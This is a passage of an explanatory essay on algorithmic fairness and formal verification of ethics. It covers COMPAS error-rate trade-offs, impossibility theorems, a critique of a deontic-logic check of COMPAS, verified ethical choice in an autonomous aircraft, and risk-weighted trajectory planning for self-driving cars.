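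The false-positive rates can be made equal by giving up one of the other equalities. To lower group A's rate to 17 per cent at the same precision, the rule would have to miss 74 per cent of that group's reoffenders. Chouldechova estimates that in Broward County it would have to miss about 70 per cent of Black reoffenders, up from 28. Alternatively, both error rates can be equalised if precision is allowed to differ. A crude way to do this is to flag 160 more people in group B who will not reoffend, which raises that group's false-positive rate to 40 per cent and cuts its precision to 39 per cent without helping anyone in group A. Chouldechova suggests that unequal precision may sometimes be the best choice, and that a court could achieve it by using a different cutoff for each group. Two defendants with the same score could then get different labels because of their race.

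The gap matters most when a flag brings a heavier penalty. Pennsylvania and Virginia allow risk scores in sentencing. Chouldechova shows that if a judge followed the score mechanically, the average sentences of people who would not reoffend would differ between the groups by the gap in false-positive rates multiplied by the extra time a flag brings. If a low score brought one year and a flag three, Black defendants in Broward County who would not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than their white counterparts. Criminal history does not fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

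### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's formula covers rules that sort people into two boxes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.3, 30 per cent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
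- Balance for the positive class: reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A short proof uses the two groups above. Let a be the average score of reoffenders and b the average score of everyone else. By the balance conditions, a and b are the same in both groups. By calibration, each group's average score equals its base rate. So:

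0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5 and 0.3a + 0.7b = 0.3

The only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, which means perfect prediction, with every reoffender scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and many other solutions would exist. For example, giving everyone the base rate as their score would meet all three conditions, but it wouldn't help a judge tell defendants apart.

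The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to software. *On Fairness and Calibration* shows that giving up one of the balance conditions lets a calibrated score satisfy a single error-rate condition, such as equal false-negative rates, but that the result is no better than randomising some of an existing predictor's predictions. A defendant could also reasonably object to having a prediction randomised.

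### How much unfairness is unavoidable

The theorem rules out perfection, but a court also needs to know how far short it must fall. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer with an equation. On one side they add up the miscalibration between groups and the imbalances in average score, with a weight for each. On the other side is a total that these must always equal:

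total = mean squared error × (group A's share of reoffenders − group A's share of non-reoffenders)

Mean squared error is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, so it falls as predictions improve. In the example, group A includes 500 of the 800 reoffenders and 500 of the 1,200 others, and these two shares differ by about 0.21. The flags can be turned into scores by assigning 0.6 to every flagged person and 0.27 to everyone else, which are the reoffending rates among flagged and unflagged people. The mean squared error is then also about 0.21, and the total is 0.044.

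Only a quarter of this total comes from the gap in false-positive rates. The rest comes from the gap in reoffending rates among people without a flag, which are 40 per cent in group A and 17 per cent in group B. Neither side of the COMPAS dispute stressed this second gap. Equal precision guarantees that flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but the rates among unflagged people can still differ widely.

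If accuracy stays the same, a change that reduces one kind of unfairness must therefore increase another, and if accuracy falls, total unfairness grows. Elzayn and Goldin tested this on the COMPAS data. As they gave their models more information, accuracy rose and total unfairness fell. Standard methods for making predictions fairer mostly shifted unfairness from one kind to another and tended to increase the total.

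The equation assumes two groups, a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole. With a graded outcome, such as income, the conflict can disappear. Suppose the only information available for prediction is whether a person's income falls in the upper or lower half of the range, and one group is mostly in the upper half. If incomes within each half are distributed the same way for both groups, a score that assigns each person the average income of their half is calibrated and balanced for both groups, even though its predictions are imperfect and the groups' incomes differ.

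A smaller total is also not always fairer. Elzayn and Goldin point out that unfairness to group A can cancel unfairness to group B in the sum. The weights reflect the number of people from each group in each category, so a wrongful year in jail counts the same as a wrongful week.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more hopeful in *The Possibility of Fairness*, arguing that people who build these systems rarely need exact equality and that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable in some settings. They rewrote the formulas with a tolerance for each measure and searched for models within those tolerances on five real-world datasets. They found many that came close to equality on false positives, false negatives and precision together, even when base rates differed moderately. This is consistent with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that near-fairness requires nearly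 equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, because the proof still allows useful departures from those conditions when small gaps are tolerated.

In the example with base rates of 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B, arithmetic allows the gaps in precision, miss rate and false-positive rate all to be 10 points or less. If precision is 65 per cent in group A and 55 per cent in group B, and the rule misses 45 per cent of reoffenders in A and 35 per cent in B, the false-positive rates are about 30 and 23 per cent. Whether anyone can build a predictor with those figures depends on the data.

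Bell and colleagues also found that near-fairness is easier when a system selects few people, as when a lender has only a small number of loans to give. Under the formula, catching a smaller share of reoffenders in both groups at the same precision narrows the gap between their false-positive rates but leaves the ratio unchanged. Suppose the rule catches only 10 per cent of reoffenders in each group, still with 60 per cent precision. The false-positive rates fall to 6.7 and 2.9 per cent, a gap of less than 4 points, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is still 2.3 times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. ProPublica's "nearly twice as likely" was a ratio of this kind, so limiting the gap in percentage points would not have answered its criticism.

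### Long checklists and contradictory metrics

Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that an auditor cannot certify a system as fair by testing it against a finite list of criteria, however long. In their framework, a system meets a criterion if the average of some quantity is the same in two groups. Two groups can have the same average age but differ in how widely their ages spread, and if the auditor adds a test for spread, they can still differ in some other way. The Smolas represent each group's data as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions, where each criterion checks one direction. A finite list leaves some directions unchecked, and if the groups' data differ at all, the system fails some criterion that is not on the list. This holds even when base rates are equal.

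The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion depends on counting every difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness. If the men in a dataset are taller than the women, a criterion that compares average heights is not met, even if height doesn't affect how anyone is treated. The Smolas acknowledge that a finite list of criteria is enough when the relevant differences are limited, for example to combinations of a fixed number of features. An auditor may therefore be able to write a complete checklist after deciding which differences matter, which is an ethical task. The framework covers two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and leaves out ideas of fairness that concern individuals or causes.

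The Smolas also calculate a minimum for the gaps between groups under a useful decision rule. They add the gap in selection rates to the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. The sum must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that the rule flags. If a rule flags 60 per cent of reoffenders and 20 per cent of others, and base rates are 20 points apart, the sum must be at least 8 points. This minimum is fairly low, which fits what Bell and colleagues found.

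Dai and Xiao (2025) argue in *Embracing Contradiction* that developers should keep fairness metrics that contradict one another. They give three reasons. Different metrics express different people's ideas of fairness, so dropping one excludes somebody's view. "Fair" also has no single definition, and several partial measures capture more of its meaning than one. Finally, a model that must do reasonably well on conflicting goals has less opportunity to exploit the quirks of any one of them.

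The last argument has the weakest support when applied to fairness. One of its main examples is a vision system that learned to label objects and judge depth at the same time. Those two skills share useful information, so they are a poor guide to two fairness criteria that provably conflict. The argument from different people's values is better. In the COMPAS case, using only one metric would have hidden either the judge's concern or the defendant's. But a court that uses both metrics must still set one cutoff, and the metrics don't determine where it should be.

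### When people respond to the rule

All these results take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) lets them change. In its model, people know the rule and comply if they gain at least as much as they lose by complying. Suppose firms want to avoid an audit, and a compliant firm escapes one 80 per cent of the time and a non-compliant firm 40 per cent. Compliance then raises a firm's chance of escaping by 40 percentage points. If escaping is worth €1,000, firms comply when it costs them €400 or less. Penn and Patty call that €1,000 the stakes.

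An institution can then remove the conflict in two steps. It first equalises the error rates, making some decisions at random if necessary. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until both comply at the same rate. The groups now have equal base rates, which is one of the two exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, so precision becomes equal too.

The drawback is that the same decision may now have different consequences for different groups. In one of Penn and Patty's examples, compliance is harder throughout one group, and without incentives 16 per cent of that group comply, compared with 50 per cent of the other. Raising the stakes for that group alone brings its rate up to 50 per cent, and no common level of stakes would make the rates equal. When compliance is not harder throughout either group, common stakes can equalise the rates. In another example, they raise both rates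 to 84 per cent. In a third, the rates are equal only if the institution penalises compliance, which lowers both to 16 per cent.

The model assumes that people can anticipate the rule, that they want the favourable decision whether or not they deserve it, and that the institution can set the stakes. Tax enforcement fits these assumptions fairly well, but COMPAS fits them badly. Penn and Patty note that a defendant cannot change a criminal record, and because the score comes before the behaviour it predicts, good conduct after release cannot improve it. A court that set different penalties by race for the same score would also replace a statistical inequality with a much more obvious one.

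### Are these criteria requirements of fairness?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness, so the theorems do not reveal a conflict within fairness. He uses an example in which people receive coins and an algorithm predicts who will get heads, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a reply to him.

In a version with simple numbers, 40 people each have a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and they are assigned at random to two rooms. In the first room, ten coins have an 80 per cent chance and ten have a 20 per cent chance. In the second, ten have a 60 per cent chance and ten have a 40 per cent chance. The algorithm reads the label, ignores the room and predicts heads whenever the chance is above half. On average, each room gets ten heads and ten tails. Of the ten people who get tails, the algorithm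 wrongly predicts heads for two in the first room and four in the second. Its precision is 80 per cent in the first room and 60 per cent in the second.

The algorithm violates both error-rate balance and predictive parity, though it is hard to see whom it has treated unfairly. This happens even though the base rates are equal. Equal base rates make the criteria compatible but do not guarantee that a good predictor meets them. The algorithm is still calibrated, because a label of 60 per cent means the same thing in both rooms. Hedden therefore holds that, of the usual statistical criteria, only calibration might be a requirement of fairness.

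This is a convincing argument against treating equal error rates as necessary in every case, but it shows less about COMPAS. According to the reply summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the criteria are not necessary for every system, but Hedden's argument does not carry over to most automated decision systems in use today, some of which may need to meet them. The coin example leaves out much of what people object to in court. Nobody knows a defendant's true chance of reoffending, defendants are not assigned to races at random, and the court's decision can send them to jail.

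*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not require calibration in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Suppose that among candidates an interviewer rates 8 out of 10, those from one town turn out to be slightly better workers than those from another. Few people would call the interviewer unfair for that reason alone.

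It is more defensible to use the criteria as evidence. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) grants that unequal error rates are naturally read as a sign of a badly designed algorithm or bad data, but finds deep statistical limitations in definitions of fairness that require equal error rates. That reading would be wrong in the coin example. In Broward County, the gap in error rates was a good reason to look further. Chouldechova found that part of the gap remained after adjusting for criminal history and age, which is more informative than the raw gap.

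### What the formulas leave out

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues objected that this research judges fairness only by the data that goes into a system and the predictions that come out. But a defendant's treatment also depends on the police who make arrests and on the judge who reads the score and may ignore it. A tool that works fairly in one county may not in another. Elzayn and Goldin partly concede this, writing that their measures can miss unfairness from badly measured data or from biased institutions around the algorithm.

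One reply is that researchers can expand the model, as Penn and Patty did when they added behaviour and penalties. Another is that the objection affects some results more than others. Leaving out the judge hardly weakens the impossibility theorems, because the conditions on the scores still conflict whatever happens outside the courtroom. The objection is much more serious for a claim that a system *is* fair because it passed certain tests, since anything the model leaves out could make that claim false.

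The most serious omission is the gap between new offences, which COMPAS aims to predict, and the records, which cover only arrests and charges. Chouldechova cites FBI figures that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19 per cent of property crimes, so many people who count as non-reoffenders may not have been caught. If half of each example group reoffended, but police caught every reoffender in group A and only 60 per cent in group B, the records would show base rates of 50 and 30 per cent, as above. A score could be perfectly calibrated to those records and still understate group B's risk, and the conflict between the criteria would come from policing, not from any difference in behaviour.

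ProPublica's dataset also contained too many reoffenders. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traced this to a mistake in how ProPublica applied a cutoff date. Correcting the mistake lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45 to 36 per cent. This changes the precision figures Northpointe relied on but barely affects the error rates ProPublica relied on.

Even with perfect records, someone must decide how bad each error is. If releasing a person who reoffends is c times as bad as detaining one who would not have, a court that minimises expected harm detains everyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1 / (1 + c). Estimates that Chouldechova cites put c between 2.6 and more than 15, which gives cutoffs of about 28 and 6 per cent. At either cutoff the court would detain the average Broward County defendant. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten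 guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. A court that applied his ratio to detention would require a 91 per cent chance of reoffending, far above the rate for the high-risk group as a whole. The probabilities are the same in each case, so the choice of c largely determines whom the court detains.

Which error is more serious also depends on how the score is used. When a flag leads to jail, the people with grounds for complaint are those whom COMPAS flagged wrongly, who in Broward County were disproportionately Black. If a flag led instead to a place in a treatment programme that people wanted, the complaint would come from reoffenders whom COMPAS did not flag, and they were disproportionately white.

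Accuracy also bears on whether to use a risk score at all. In pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, COMPAS gave the reoffender the higher score about 64 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a coin toss. By Northpointe's own rule of thumb, 70 per cent is satisfactory. Only 20 per cent of the people COMPAS flagged for violent reoffending went on to commit a violent crime. One could reasonably conclude from these figures that nobody should lose their liberty because of such a prediction.

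Chouldechova answers that the alternative is usually worse, since a large literature finds statistical instruments more accurate than professional judgement, and judges may be biased too. That is a good reason to prefer a score to a judge's guess about the future, but it doesn't justify basing detention on predictions. A court could instead detain people only for what they have already done. If it does rely on predictions, dropping the software will not avoid the conflict between fairness criteria, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to judges as well. It will also make error rates harder to measure, since judges seldom write down a probability.

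## A theorem prover's check of COMPAS against ethical rules

The fairness theorems hold for every risk score, so they reveal nothing specific to COMPAS. Priya and Rao (2025) try to judge COMPAS itself in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*. In the March 2026 version, they write five ethical rules for COMPAS in logic, give a theorem prover the rules and records of real defendants, and report that COMPAS breaks three of them and is therefore unethical. But their formulas mean something quite different from the rules as stated in English, so the verdict shows almost nothing about COMPAS.

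### Duties over time

Standard Deontic Logic cannot express when a duty applies. Priya and Rao add three operators from temporal logic, which deals with statements whose truth changes over time:

- □p, "always p": p is true now and at every later time.
- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later time.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later time, and p is true at every moment before that.

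They use these and the usual deontic operators to write axioms about AI systems in general. A system is fair if it does not consider sensitive attributes such as race. An ethical system is always fair, an unfair system is biased, and a biased system is not ethical. So a system that stops being fair also stops being ethical.

Some of the axioms have consequences that Priya and Rao almost certainly did not intend. Under one of them, any system whose decisions are explained by an external tool is ethical. Since ethical systems are always fair, attaching such a tool to COMPAS would make it fair forever. Another axiom, ¬□(fair in training → fair in use), is meant to express that a system that is fair in training may not be fair in use. But ¬□ means "at some time not", so the axiom implies that every system will at some time be fair in training and unfair in use.

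### Five rules and their data fields

A theorem prover has no built-in definitions of words like "assess" or "appeal", so someone has to assign a data field to each one, a step called encoding. Priya and Rao use the Broward County data fields for race, number of prior offences, COMPAS score and reoffending. Like ProPublica, they treat a score of 5 or more as labelling someone a reoffender.

| Rule in English | Meaning of the formula with the data fields filled in | Reported verdict |
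|---|---|---|
| (a) COMPAS may always assess people with prior offences | It is always permissible that, if a person has prior offences, that person reoffended | Satisfied |
| (b) COMPAS must assess people without using sensitive attributes | It is obligatory that, if a person is not African-American, that person reoffended | Not satisfied |
| (c) COMPAS must not label people reoffenders because of sensitive attributes | It is forbidden that, if a person is African-American, that person scored 5 or more | Not satisfied |
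| (d) COMPAS must not label people reoffenders if they have no prior offences | It is forbidden that, if a person has no prior offences, that person scored 5 or more | Not satisfied |
| (e) People labelled reoffenders may eventually appeal | If a person scored 5 or more, it is eventually permissible that the person's label is "High" | Satisfied |

The clearest error is in the formula for rule (b), which represents "assess" by the field for whether the person reoffended and "uses sensitive attributes" by the field for being African-American. This turns a rule about how COMPAS should work into a requirement that everyone who is not African-American reoffend. In ProPublica's data, 61 per cent of white defendants did not reoffend, and each of them is a counterexample. The formula does not include the COMPAS score, so the verdict would be the same whatever scores the defendants had received.

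Rules (c) and (d) also contain a logical error. "If A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so forbidding it means requiring A without B. Applied to every defendant, rule (c) requires each of them to be African-American and to score below 5, so a white defendant violates it whatever their score. Rule (d) likewise requires every defendant to have no prior offences. The natural way to write these rules is to forbid "A *and* B". Rule (d) would then have been a real test, because a single defendant with no prior offences and a score of 5 or more would break it. Rule (c) would have forbidden COMPAS to give any African-American a high score, whatever the reason.

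The satisfied rules are no more informative. The data contain no field for appeals, so the algorithm uses the label "High" instead, and the result does not depend on whether anyone in Broward County could contest a score. Priya and Rao also tested a system that approves loans. There, "may appeal" means that the lender rejected the application, so the rule that rejected applicants may appeal holds by definition. Another loan rule, that the system must give every applicant a decision, became "it is obligatory that the system approves the loan or does not approve it", which a lender would satisfy even if it threw every application away unread.

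One of the loan rules matches its English description fairly well. It requires the same decision for any two applicants with similar incomes and credit scores. The loan system failed this rule, and Priya and Rao take the failure as evidence of a disparity between men and women. But the formula does not mention gender, and any lender with a fixed income cutoff would fail the rule if two similar applicants fell on opposite sides of the cutoff.

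### What the solver established

The prover, Z3, is a satisfiability solver. It searches for a way to make every formula in a set true together. It returns "satisfiable" if it finds one and "unsatisfiable" if it proves that none exists. Priya and Rao read "satisfiable" as "the system obeys the rule" and "unsatisfiable" as "the system breaks it".

That reading is doubtful for obligations, because an obligation does not become false when somebody breaks it. Records of what happened can show a violation, but they are consistent with almost any set of duties. The printed algorithm also places no conditions on how "permissible" and "obligatory" behave, so Z3 can assign them any interpretation and could therefore satisfy each of the five rules when checked alone. In the printed version, however, the rules accumulate in the solver, so rule (c) fails because it contradicts rule (a). Rule (e) then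 fails too, although the paper reports it as satisfied.

The five reported verdicts follow if everything counts as permissible and "obligatory" just means "true". The paper's proof for rule (b) does leave out the obligation operator. On this reading, however, no system could satisfy a prohibition, and rule (b) fails because of who was in the dataset and what they did. The paper's example of a violation is a person with a COMPAS score of 1 whose recorded outcome is also 1. By the paper's own threshold, a score of 1 is not a prediction of reoffending, so this appears to be a reoffender whom COMPAS missed, which is a prediction error that doesn't involve race.

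Priya and Rao list race among the possible inputs to COMPAS, but ProPublica reported that race is not one of the questions. The dataset has a race column because the county recorded each defendant's race, so the column is not evidence that the score uses race. A faithful version of rule (c) would test whether a defendant's score changes when only the race changes. If race is not an input, the score cannot change, so COMPAS would pass even if other answers, such as past arrests, served as a stand-in for race. Priya and Rao's definition of unfairness includes such stand-ins, but none of their five formulas tests for them.

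The paper also acknowledges that it examines only the recorded inputs and outputs of COMPAS, not its inner workings, and that its results are illustrations on example datasets, not claims about deployed systems. It notes that fairness has many conflicting definitions, of which it captures a few, and that formal work should support ethical deliberation without replacing it. These cautions are right, but none of them covers a formula that fails to match its rule. The paper also exceeds its own stated limits when it concludes that both systems are "using sensitive features in their decision-making process quite often".

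### What a proof can guarantee

Verification works better when the formula describes the program that makes the decision. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) verified a program that chooses among plans for an uncrewed aircraft. A separate planner proposes the plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would violate. The program chooses using a ranking in which harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

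Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe the test case, an emergency landing with up to four options. Landing in an empty field violates no principle. An empty public road and a field with power lines both risk damage to property, and the fourth option is a field with people in it. The team used a model checker, which goes through every possible run of a program, whereas ordinary testing tries only a sample. Four sites can be available in 15 combinations, and the checker confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if there is no empty field. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) gives the general rule that the program chooses a plan that violates a principle only when all the other options are worse, though they need only be no better, since the road and the power lines violate the same principle.

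This guarantee rules out a class of programming errors. But Dennis and colleagues promise the most ethical plan only "to the best of its beliefs". If the aircraft's cameras miss a family having a picnic in a field, the planner will label the field as empty, and the aircraft may land on them without violating anything the team proved.

The proof also does not support the ranking, because the ranking is one of its premises. The team proved a statement of the form "given this ranking, the program chooses a plan that no other plan beats". If someone ranked property above people, the program would choose the field with people instead of the road, and a statement of the same form could be proved. Dennis and Fisher make this point about a similar project, in which a robot used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to decide how to keep a person away from danger. They showed that the robot broke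 a lower law only when every alternative broke a higher one, but they did not show that anyone affected would want those laws.

Having the people affected read and approve the ranking may not be enough. Dennis and Fisher give an example from their own work, a smart home programmed with the doctrine of double effect. This principle from Catholic ethics allows an act that has bad side effects, but not one that uses a bad effect as the means to a good one. They gave "the lights are on" a value of −1, for the electricity used, and "people are safe" a value of 10. When a fire broke out at night in the model, people needed light to see their way out. The house did not evacuate them, because having the lights on counted as a bad effect that served as the means to a good one.

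Each line of this model looks reasonable, and someone asked to approve it could easily have missed the problem. Dennis and Fisher looked for it by checking whether the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or night. Such checks test the choice of rules because the expected answer comes from people, not from the rules themselves. The team could not agree on a repair. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to anything. That gets people out of the house, but the same reasoning could be used to defend pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, which the doctrine is supposed to forbid. The person who pushed him could equally argue that the man's body stops the trolley and his death is merely a further consequence.

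### Joining logic to learned systems

The aircraft's program is easy to verify because it consists of explicit rules. According to Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, systems built from symbols and rules are more transparent, but learned systems typically cope better with large and varied tasks. Several groups are trying to build systems with both strengths.

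One way is to let a language model do the translating. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) used language models to translate short ethical arguments into a chosen logic, and Isabelle, the prover Singh used, to check them. If the proof failed, the model was given the step that had failed and revised the argument, up to three times. In one of the 103 cases, a patient confused by a high fever refuses a simple treatment that would save his life. The argument is that his refusal is not autonomous, so it gives no reason to withhold treatment, and the doctor ought to treat him.

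GPT-4o with Standard Deontic Logic did best, producing a valid argument in 77.67 per cent of cases, although that logic cannot handle Chisholm's broken promise. Fewer arguments were valid in ordinary first-order logic, which has no built-in notion of duty. The conditional logics designed for duties that arise when another duty is broken led to more syntax errors. Both models tested are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

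Success here means that the conclusion follows from the premises after the model has revised them. Farjami and colleagues check that the premises are consistent, which rules out proving the conclusion from a contradiction. But a model can also complete a proof by adding the premise that people dispute, such as "if a refusal is not autonomous, the doctor ought to treat". The proof is then valid, but a relative who knows that the patient refused the same treatment when he was well has just as much reason to object. The method is still useful because the disputed premise is written down where the relative can find it.

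*Formal Raising*, an October 2026 proposal, recommends formal checks throughout an AI system's development, including training and evaluation. Its demonstration system ranks ethical properties by priority. When two actions violate exactly the same properties, the system reports a tie instead of picking one. Developers could then write new training examples or add a property to cover the case. In the aircraft example, a tie would show that the ranking does not distinguish the road from the power lines.

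The demonstration is a short C program that takes yes-or-no facts as input, such as whether an action manipulates someone. The proposal includes the example of an assistant that uses misleading emotional pressure to steer a user's decision. The program rejects this if something else has already identified the message as manipulative. In a chatbot, another learned model would probably make that judgement, and the formal check would not catch its mistakes.

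### Cheap proofs and hard specifications

Proofs have quickly become cheap enough that their cost is no longer a good reason to doubt that formal verification will matter much for AI. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, and according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45 per cent came with code for the proof assistant Lean. In August, OpenAI had put the cost of each of ten earlier results at under $2,000 (Willison, 2026). *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can verify their own papers.

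Stating the right theorem is still difficult. Xena gives a two-line Lean example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. In OpenAI's release, 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the formal and informal versions diverge "in subtle or significant ways". Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalised research, warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

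Mathematicians can compare the code with an exact statement, and they can detect a false version of Fermat's theorem because nobody can prove it. Ethical rules lack both safeguards. "Without using sensitive attributes" has no agreed exact form, and when the garbled version of rule (b) failed, this looked like a discovery about COMPAS. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) therefore treats judging whether a formalised norm is adequate as a separate task that must continue as long as the norm is in use.

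Researchers can also use quick proofs for that task, by testing a formula on systems whose behaviour they already know before they trust it. A coin toss ignores race, so it should pass rule (b), and a score that adds three points for Black defendants should fail. If Priya and Rao had tried this, the coin toss would have failed too, and they would have known that something was wrong with the formula. Researchers could also ask someone who has not seen the English rule to translate the formula back into English.

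### Rules in ordinary language

Companies that build chatbots mostly avoid formal encoding by writing their rules in ordinary language and training models to follow them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) distinguishes between setting clear rules and cultivating good judgement. Clear rules are more transparent and predictable, make violations easier to spot, and do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. Anthropic still relies mainly on judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions, because rules do not cover every situation.

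The gain in coverage is large. A model trained on the sentence "do not let race affect your assessment" can apply it to a loan, a job reference or a joke, and may recognise when a postcode is a proxy for race. Nobody has to choose a data field to represent "affect". Such a model would also be unlikely to leave people in a burning house to save electricity, because its training data includes many descriptions of fires.

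The drawback is that nobody can prove that the model obeys. Testers can try thousands of conversations, but they can't guarantee its behaviour in every case as a model checker could, and two testers may disagree about whether an answer was fair. If Dennis and colleagues' aircraft lands in the wrong place, an engineer can find out whether the ranking, the label or the program was at fault, but it is much harder to tell whether a chatbot that gives a biased answer misunderstood the sentence, weighed it against another or ignored it.

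Formal checks are therefore most useful for rules whose terms already correspond to something a computer records. One example is "Never send a customer's file outside the company without a manager's approval." The file, the destination and the approval are all recorded, so a simple program can block the action whatever the model's goal. "Treat customers fairly" doesn't correspond to recorded data in this way. If a company invented measures for it, the check could give an exact answer to a different question from the one intended, as the check of COMPAS did.

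## Distributing crash risk in a self-driving car's planner

A self-driving car measures the position, speed and size of the objects around it, so a rule about physical danger is much easier to connect to its data than a rule about treating people fairly. For years, however, the debate about the ethics of these cars concentrated on a rare situation in which the brakes have failed and the car must hit one group of people or another. In the Moral Machine, an online experiment described in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), more than 40 million people faced such choices, with victims who varied in age, gender and social status.

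In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) instead considered how a car should spread risk among people during ordinary driving. Suppose a car is between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the truck puts the car's passengers in more danger, and moving towards the cyclist endangers the cyclist. Nobody is about to die, but the car has to take some position in the lane, and over millions of journeys that position affects who gets hurt.

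### From trajectories to risks

The planner, which the team developed at the Technical University of Munich, repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It generates many trajectories for the next two seconds by varying the car's speed and its position across the road, and estimates the risk that each trajectory creates for each road user.
2. It sets aside trajectories that the car cannot physically drive, that lead to a predicted collision, or that exceed a maximum acceptable risk.
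3. It gives each remaining trajectory a cost, which combines risk with comfort and progress towards the destination.
4. It selects the trajectory with the lowest cost.

Risk again means expected harm. To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network predicts where each road user will go, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around the most likely path. From this the planner calculates the probability that the car and the other person will be in the same place. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on how much a collision would change a person's speed. For road users A and B with masses m and speeds v, whose directions differ by an angle α, A's change of speed is:

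Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

The square root is their speed relative to each other. Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist from behind while travelling 10 metres per second faster, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 100 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. An S-shaped curve then converts the change of speed into harm:

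H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The team estimated the coefficients from American crash data, and c_area represents the side of the vehicle that takes the impact. People not enclosed in a vehicle have a separate curve, which assigns more harm to the same change of speed. The harm H is the estimated probability that the crash causes at least a serious injury. The risk R to a person is the maximum of crash probability times H over the trajectory.

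### Comparing sets of risks

Each trajectory now comes with a list of risks, one for each road user, and the planner needs a way to rank the lists. It uses three measures, all of which it tries to keep low. For n road users:

- Total risk: T = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n. Dividing by n keeps the measure comparable between busy and empty roads.
- Inequality: E = the average of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users.
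- Worst harm: M = (the largest H)^γ, where γ is at least 1. This ignores how likely the collision is.

Minimising T is the utilitarian choice, and it is risk-neutral because it ranks trajectories by expected harm alone. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the worst-harm measure to John Rawls, the American philosopher who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members.

Each measure gives absurd results when used alone. In one of Geisslinger's examples, minimising inequality means choosing certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10 per cent chance of slight harm to one of them, because the two people's risks are then equal. Minimising worst harm means accepting a certain harm of 0.9 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 1. Minimising total risk can put nearly all the danger on one person. The planner therefore adds the measures together with weights:

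risk cost = w_T × T + w_E × E + w_M × M

Suppose there are three road users and two possible trajectories.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 0.01, 0.01, 0.07 | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 |
| Total risk, T | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Inequality, E | 0.04 | 0 |
| Worst harm, M (with γ = 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A has the lower total risk, while B is better on inequality and worst harm. With equal weights of one third, A costs 0.36 and B costs 0.18, so the car drives B. It drives A only if:

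0.01 × w_T > 0.04 × w_E + 0.5 × w_M

The planner chooses A only if total risk has more than 80 per cent of the weight when the rest is on inequality, or more than 98 per cent when the rest is on worst harm. With 97 per cent on total risk and 3 per cent on worst harm, for example, it would still choose B.

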